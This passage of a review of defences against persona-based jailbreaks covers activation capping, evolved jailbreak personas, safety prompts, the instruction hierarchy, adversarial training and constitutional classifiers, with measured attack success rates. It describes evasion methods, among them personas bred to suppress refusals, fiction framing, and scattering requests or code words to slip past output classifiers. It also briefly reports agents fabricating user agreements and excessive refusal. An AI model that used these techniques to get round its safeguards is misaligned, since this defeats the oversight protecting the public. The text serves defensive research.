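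The axes in other languages were less similar to the English one, with similarities ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Languages that appear less on the web generally had axes less similar to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 despite its large share of the web. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant persona may include an element of rule-following that the English one lacks, because a Chinese company developed Qwen.

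Despite these differences, steering towards the Assistant end was about as effective a defence with the English axis as with each language's own axis, apart from a difference of 1.8 percentage points at the weakest setting.

The floor is a bigger problem. In all 30 other languages, Qwen's ordinary answers lay below the floor that the English data had set, and they were lowest in languages with little text on the web. A developer who applied the English floor everywhere would change a Swahili speaker's ordinary answers the most. Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether this would make the answers worse or better. They recommend setting the floor separately for each language. (GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts, and no human checked its work, so some of the differences may come from poor translations.)

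### Characters that capping might miss

The axis measures distance from the Assistant, not harm, so capping works best against characters who are both strange and harmful. The shopping assistant's attacker used such a character, an all-knowing being above the law. Several other attackers chose more ordinary roles. The Morris II prompt told the model to be an email assistant with a different name, and GTG-1002 told Claude that it worked for a security firm. Consultants and analysts lie near the Assistant end of the axis, so these roles may never bring the activations below the floor, in which case capping would do nothing. Nobody seems to have measured this.

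The same could be true of attacks that don't give the model a role, such as Freysa's redefined payment function or the comment that made Copilot turn off its approvals. Lu and colleagues tested only persona jailbreaks and don't claim that capping works against other attacks.

Measuring harmful traits directly might catch some of the characters that measuring distance misses. A persona vector for "evil", for example, should separate the demon from the angel. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a vector on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned for evil behavior. Successful persona jailbreaks strongly raised the model's projection on the vector, while plain malicious requests that failed left it near the baseline. The study compared successful attacks with failed ones in a model trained to have the trait, so it doesn't show how well the vector would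 warn of an attack on an ordinary model.

Steering a model towards a pleasant persona can also make it less safe. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 produced unsafe output in 60.0 per cent of cases when steered towards an agreeable and conscientious persona. The rate was 28.8 per cent with a neutral persona at the same strength, and 25.6 per cent with one that combined several dark traits. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, showed no clear effect of this kind. These persona directions are not the Assistant Axis, but the result is a good reason to test each new model before steering it towards a character that sounds helpful.

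Removing the role may also fail to restore refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) separated the direction that a role-play prompt adds to a model's activations from the direction associated with refusing. When the researchers suppressed only the role-play direction, 79.5 per cent of attacks still succeeded. Strengthening only the refusal direction lowered the rate to 38.0 per cent, and doing both lowered it to 17.5 per cent. The researchers consider the combination necessary mainly for models that are not transformers, and Lu and colleagues' three models are all transformers. The combination would be worth trying with capping anyway, because many capped answers were still harmful.

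Capping has apparently not yet faced a published adaptive attack. The 1,100 prompts came from a 2023 method that predates capping, so they could not have been designed to get around it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) shows how much this can matter for defences that work on activations. Certain attacks had a reported success rate of 0 per cent against JBShield, another such defence. An attack designed with JBShield in mind succeeded up to 53.4 per cent of the time against the version that detects jailbreaks and 30.7 per cent against the version that also counteracts them.

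The same researchers then built a replacement defence. Even with full knowledge of it, the strongest attacker succeeded only 7 per cent of the time, and the attack took 13 times as much compute. A defence that works on activations can therefore withstand an adaptive attack, but each one has to be tested against such attacks. An obvious way to attack capping would be to search for a harmful character whose activations stay above the floor. The two-turn test suggests that such characters are rare, but it doesn't rule them out.

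### Tools, wanted role-play and access to the model

All of Lu and colleagues' experiments used chat. A capped model that gives a safer answer about fraud might still call a payment function, since some models that refuse a request in chat carry it out as agents. This is more worrying because the experiments found that technical tasks keep a model near the Assistant end. If an agent drifts little while it writes code or searches a database, it may handle a stolen customer list without its projection falling to the floor where capping takes effect.

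The choice of models also limits the findings. None of the three was at the frontier when the paper came out, none had reasoning training, and the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. They also doubt that a single linear direction can represent everything about the assistant. Some of its character may be in the model's weights without showing up in the activations, and capping would not affect that part.

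Many users ask for role-play with no bad intentions. A novelist may want a convincing villain, and Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant end. In the conversation about inside information, a capped Qwen still agreed to play the broker but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused. A developer would want that behaviour there, but a novelist couldn't use a villain who keeps recommending legal alternatives. The four benchmarks showed no loss of ability from capping, but none of them measured fiction or acting, which capping seems most likely to damage.

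Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) lets anyone compare a capped and an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B in a free-form chat or in prepared conversations, including one about tax fraud. Neuronpedia can offer this because Llama's weights are public. A shop that rents a closed model over the internet only exchanges text with it, so only the model's provider could apply the cap. With an open model, the shop could apply the cap itself, but an attacker running his own copy would leave it out.

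Builders without access to activations can only look for drift in the text. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector that does this for coding agents, watching for cases where an agent forgets the user's rules or invents agreements the user never made. In a test with 120 cases, its warnings made the agents fabricate significantly less. The warnings had no significant effect on the other three measures, though the agents did slightly worse on one of them, refusing destructive actions. The researchers suspect the warnings caused this by spelling out the bad behaviour they were meant to prevent.

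## Safety prompts, training and classifiers tested against role-play jailbreaks

A developer who builds on a closed model cannot use activation capping but can add a warning to the system prompt. The company that runs the model can also train it to put the developer's rules above a user's requests, and can use classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. In published tests, attackers got around warnings easily and succeeded less often against better-trained models. Classifiers worked best, but only on the few topics they cover.

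### Personas bred to prevent refusals

Shah and colleagues' personas each suited one category of harm. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked for personas that would stop a model from refusing any request. They started with 35 characters from novels and films and improved them with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. In each round, a language model made ten new personas by blending pairs or rewriting single ones, and the researchers kept the 35 that led to the fewest refusals. Forty rounds took four and a half hours.

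The researchers then put the best persona for each model in its system prompt and sent each model 520 harmful requests from a public collection. GPT-4o refused almost none of them, though it had refused almost all of them without a persona. The researchers tried three defences. The first added a warning to the system prompt, saying that the model knew right from wrong and would not easily adopt a bad persona. The second had GPT-4o reword the persona before the model read it, and the third used a published template that tells the model to put safety first.

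| Share of harmful requests refused | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Persona, no defence | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Persona with warning | 48.5% | 5.0% |
| Persona, reworded | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Persona with safety-first template | 16.2% | 18.5% |

The warning restored almost half of GPT-4o's refusals but hardly any of GPT-4o-mini's. This difference may come from the personas rather than the models, because the researchers tested each model with a single, different persona. The warning's effect also depended on the requests. On a second set of 1,200 jailbreak prompts, it raised GPT-4o's refusal rate to only 18.8 per cent, compared with 23.3 per cent for rewording.

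Zhang and colleagues evolved these personas without any defence in place. An attacker who knew about the warning could run the same search against a model that had it, and would probably find a more effective persona.

### Fewer refusals, but few harmful answers

GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 99.2 to 0.8 per cent, but the share of its answers that a second model judged harmful rose only from 3.7 to 4.4 per cent. It mostly avoided giving harmful help without refusing, for example by deflecting the request. This result illustrates why Souly and colleagues had warned against counting every answer without a refusal as a successful jailbreak. The table shows how well each defence restored refusals, but few answers were harmful even without a defence.

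The personas were more effective when combined with another attack. PAP, a method that rewrites a request to seem innocent, got harmful answers from GPT-4o 54.6 per cent of the time by itself and 71.2 per cent with a persona. The three defences were tested only against the persona by itself, so the results don't show whether a warning would help against the combination.

When the researchers instead selected the personas that produced the most harmful answers, the best one got harmful answers from GPT-4o-mini on 45.1 per cent of the second set, compared with 22.5 per cent without a persona. But this persona no longer made PAP more effective.

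The persona was again in the system prompt, which a customer can't change. Zhang and colleagues also tried the 35 original personas in other positions. GPT-4o-mini's lowest refusal rate was 47.5 per cent with a persona in the system prompt, 62.7 per cent with one at the start of the user's message, and 84.8 per cent with one at the end. Such a persona would therefore probably help a customer less than the table suggests, at least with the smaller model. The original personas barely affected GPT-4o, which refused more than 93 per cent of the requests in every position.

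### What adaptive attacks did to safety prompts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

Three of the 12 defences were safety prompts. Two, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, mark or repeat the trusted instructions so that the model does not follow injected ones. Attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as rarely as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The third, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks, but the best attack on it succeeded 98 per cent of the time. One of the successful prompts presented the harmful request as research for a spy thriller.

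The researchers gave their attacks plenty of computing power, so an ordinary customer would not reach these rates alone. But people can do very well without that computing power. More than 500 people took part in an online contest against some of the same defences. As a group, they solved every task in a selection on which an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

### The instruction hierarchy

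In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a fixed ranking of the sources of instructions, to make system prompts harder to override. OpenAI's current version ranks the provider's system message first, then the builder's instructions, then the user's message, and finally anything a tool returns, such as a web page.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible answers, and goes through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that source i allows, then:

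Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Each source can narrow the choice left by the sources above it but cannot widen it again. In the shop, the builder's instructions exclude every answer that refunds more than 50 dollars. If a customer asks the assistant to talk like a pirate, many of the remaining answers do so, and the assistant should play along. If he asks for 400 dollars, none of the remaining answers will do, so the assistant should ignore the request. (Taken literally, the formula discards a source's entire message if any part of it conflicts with a higher rule. A useful assistant would have to apply it to each instruction separately, and decline the refund in a pirate's voice.)

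This is well suited to countering a persona such as DAN, which openly tells the model to drop higher-ranking rules. It is less useful against GTG-1002's cover story or the new meaning that the winner of Freysa gave to the payment function. Neither contradicts a higher-ranking order, so a model could follow the ranking correctly and still accept either one.

### Training against attacks written during training

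Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they train a model on attacks and reward it for resisting them. If they prepare the attacks in advance, the model may learn to resist only those. Circuit Breakers, one of the 12 defences, used attacks prepared in advance, and an adaptive attack beat it 100 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image recognition, where adversarial training produced real robustness only if developers kept searching for new attacks during training. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack they had searched for.

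OpenAI's IH-Challenge, published in March 2026 with Nasr as a co-author, applies this approach to the instruction hierarchy. Each exercise has a simple rule from a high-ranking source, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it. A second model, which has no safety training, writes the attack. It tries a message on the model in training and revises it based on the result, within a limited number of tries. The model in training then answers the final version several times and is rewarded for the answers that pass the check. As the model in training improves, the attacking model has to find better attacks.

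The researchers left jailbreaks for harmful content out of the exercises because a simple program can't judge whether an answer is harmful. They did include harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they removed these requests, the model's average robustness rose from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but its helpfulness score in the safety tests fell from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent because it refused too much.

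The full training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. It also improved behaviour the exercises had not covered. The training reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent when the system prompt contained a safety policy, so a safety prompt may be more effective in a model that has learned to rank it above the user's message.

A harder test used 127 paid workers, who could keep refining their attacks. Those who succeeded against a given combination of model and rule type shared a bounty, usually 510 dollars. The workers got the original model to break a rule in 36.2 per cent of their assignments and the trained one in 11.7 per cent. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each answer for broken rules, reduced the trained model's rate to 7.1 per cent. Single attempts succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time on the original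 model and 0.4 per cent on the trained one.

These rates are low for a single attacker, but a public application has many. Most combinations in the test had 17 workers. If each of 17 people had an independent 11.7 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88 per cent of the time and could then tell the others how. Real chances are not independent, since some rules are easier to break than others, so the true figure is probably lower.

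The training slightly weakened the model's chat answers, which beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66 per cent of comparisons, down from 71 per cent. Scores in science and maths hardly changed. The results combine many kinds of attack, so it is unclear how much the training helps against personas in particular. The trained model was noticeably better than the original at resisting a fake system message, one of the attacks that the researchers held back for testing. The winner of Freysa had used a similar method, imitating an administrator's session.

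Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished version, and the attacker's success rate gradually rose. It rose more slowly when the monitor checked the answers, although the monitor had added little protection against fixed attacks.

### Classifiers with a written constitution

Anthropic has developed a more elaborate monitor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It uses two language models in addition to Claude. One reads the user's input before Claude answers. The other reads the answer as Claude writes it and estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

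The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, the one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes sample questions and answers for each item. The developers then translate and reword these, combine them with known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. They can cover a new danger by adding it to the list and generating more examples.

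Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Someone trying to build a weapon would need such a method because they would have many questions. About 183 of those invited were active, and participants knew how the system was built. They tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and submitted 113 reports over an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No report contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, although nine contained answers to more than six.

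(One report seemed to succeed at first. A programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier raised the alarm.)

The prototype was too strict for real use, since it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. It reduced the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. However, the participants spent their 3,000 hours of testing on the prototype and never attacked the improved version.

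### Why a persona may not help against a content check

A persona affects the model that adopts it, but the output classifier only evaluates the text that model writes. Instructions for making a poison contain much the same steps whether the narrator is a chemist or a pirate, and the classifier's training data includes many examples of this kind of role-play.

The contest supports this explanation. Participants tried role-play and templates like DAN, but the best reports relied mainly on rewording questions until they sounded harmless and on getting very long answers, which earned points in the automatic scoring without necessarily being useful. Well-known universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful purpose obvious were not among the successes. The evidence is indirect, because participants could mix techniques and nobody tested the same attacks with and without a persona.

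Anthropic also tested a sample of the contest prompts, which succeeded about 16 per cent of the time on a model without safety training, 14 per cent with safety training, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers added. Sharma and colleagues think the first two rates are low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. Even so, adding the classifiers reduced the success rate much more than safety training did.

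A content check works only for the topics in its constitution, and none of these classifiers would protect the shop. A request to refund 400 dollars contains nothing harmful in itself, and neither does the command that opened the windows in the calendar attack. The refund is wrong only because it exceeds the shop's limit. The shop could train a classifier to recognise excessive refunds, but a check in the payment code is cheaper and more reliable.

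Classifiers that cover more topics also refuse more requests. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the wider list of weapons from the contest, they wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic.

### The 2026 classifiers

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the 2025 design by hiding the content. Some scattered a request through a long harmless text and had the model put it back together. Others had the model answer in code words that the output classifier could not interpret because it processed the answer without the question. These attacks also made the model less capable, and two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent. But the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce capability less.

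In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they had a smaller classifier screen every exchange first and pass on only the suspicious ones.

In the final version, a linear probe screens exchanges. It calculates a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already produces, so it adds almost no computation. Activation capping also measures activations along a chosen direction, but the probe measures signs of harmful content, which even a character close to the normal assistant could produce. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores.

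The table shows how many high-risk vulnerabilities paid testers found in each system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost compared with the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
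| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

The reduction in compute is large and easy to measure. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the rate for the rebuilt 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The bounties, the questions and the guarded models also changed between the tests. The authors compare the 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of that improvement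 did not come from the new design.

In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The paid testers had found none, so the result for the final version shouldn't be treated as proof that no universal jailbreak exists. In Zhu and colleagues' later study, one of the 28 jailbreaks got past Anthropic's classifiers nearly every time.

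Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including four detectors simpler than Constitutional Classifiers, which they did not test. Most of the four were small models trained to recognise jailbreaks and injected instructions. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of the detectors and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth. After each try, the attacker saw the detector's confidence score, which helps a great deal and is not normally available to an outsider.

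### No measure rated as prevention

In their review of defences, Brodt and colleagues distinguish measures that prevent a stage of an attack from measures that only make it less likely to succeed. They list five kinds against privilege escalation and put all five in the second group:

- **Alignment** trains the model, for example with adversarial examples or the instruction hierarchy.
- **Prompt perturbation** rewords or slightly alters the input so that a carefully built jailbreak stops working.
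- **Ensemble oversight** requires several agents to agree before the application acts.
- **Prompt segmentation** marks the instructions or repeats them, as Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching do.
- **Structure enforcement** makes users fill in fixed fields and keeps data separate from instructions.

The test results support this rating, since attackers succeeded at least sometimes against every such defence in the studies above. The five do not include classifiers that check answers for harmful content. The closest entry is for filters that look for injected prompts. Brodt and colleagues list these filters under initial access and also rate them as only reducing the risk.

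They seem too optimistic in saying that the instruction hierarchy, unlike adversarial training, does not need constant updating as new attacks appear. OpenAI's 2026 work combined the two, and retraining GPT-5-Mini with newly written attacks cut the workers' success rate by about two thirds. Even if the ranking itself does not need updating, models evidently need further training to keep following it under new attacks.

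### Frontier models in July 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 study by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared how well four companies' leading models were protected against jailbreaks. The researchers built jailbreaks from 67 components, including personas, fictional stories, false authority and encodings. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts, using requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of these areas.

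| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Attackers can choose which model to use, so the weakest model matters most for preventing people from building weapons. The differences between providers matter more to a company choosing a model for its own product. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in the test. Newer models are not always safer. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological jailbreaks that experts found in Grok 4.3, but in every other area it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

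The two models with zero successful jailbreaks may still be vulnerable. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that could mean hundreds of thousands of jailbreaks. The test also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which did much better than fixed attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study. Timm and colleagues describe their test as a minimum standard that a secure model should pass, and say that passing it doesn't guarantee security.

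Attackers in the test could also write the system prompt and invent earlier turns of the conversation, so in that respect the models faced a harder test than an outside attack. But the test covered the topics on which companies have worked hardest to protect their models, and where classifiers like Anthropic's can help. A model that resisted all 1,500 combinations might still approve a refund above its limit for a customer with a convincing story.
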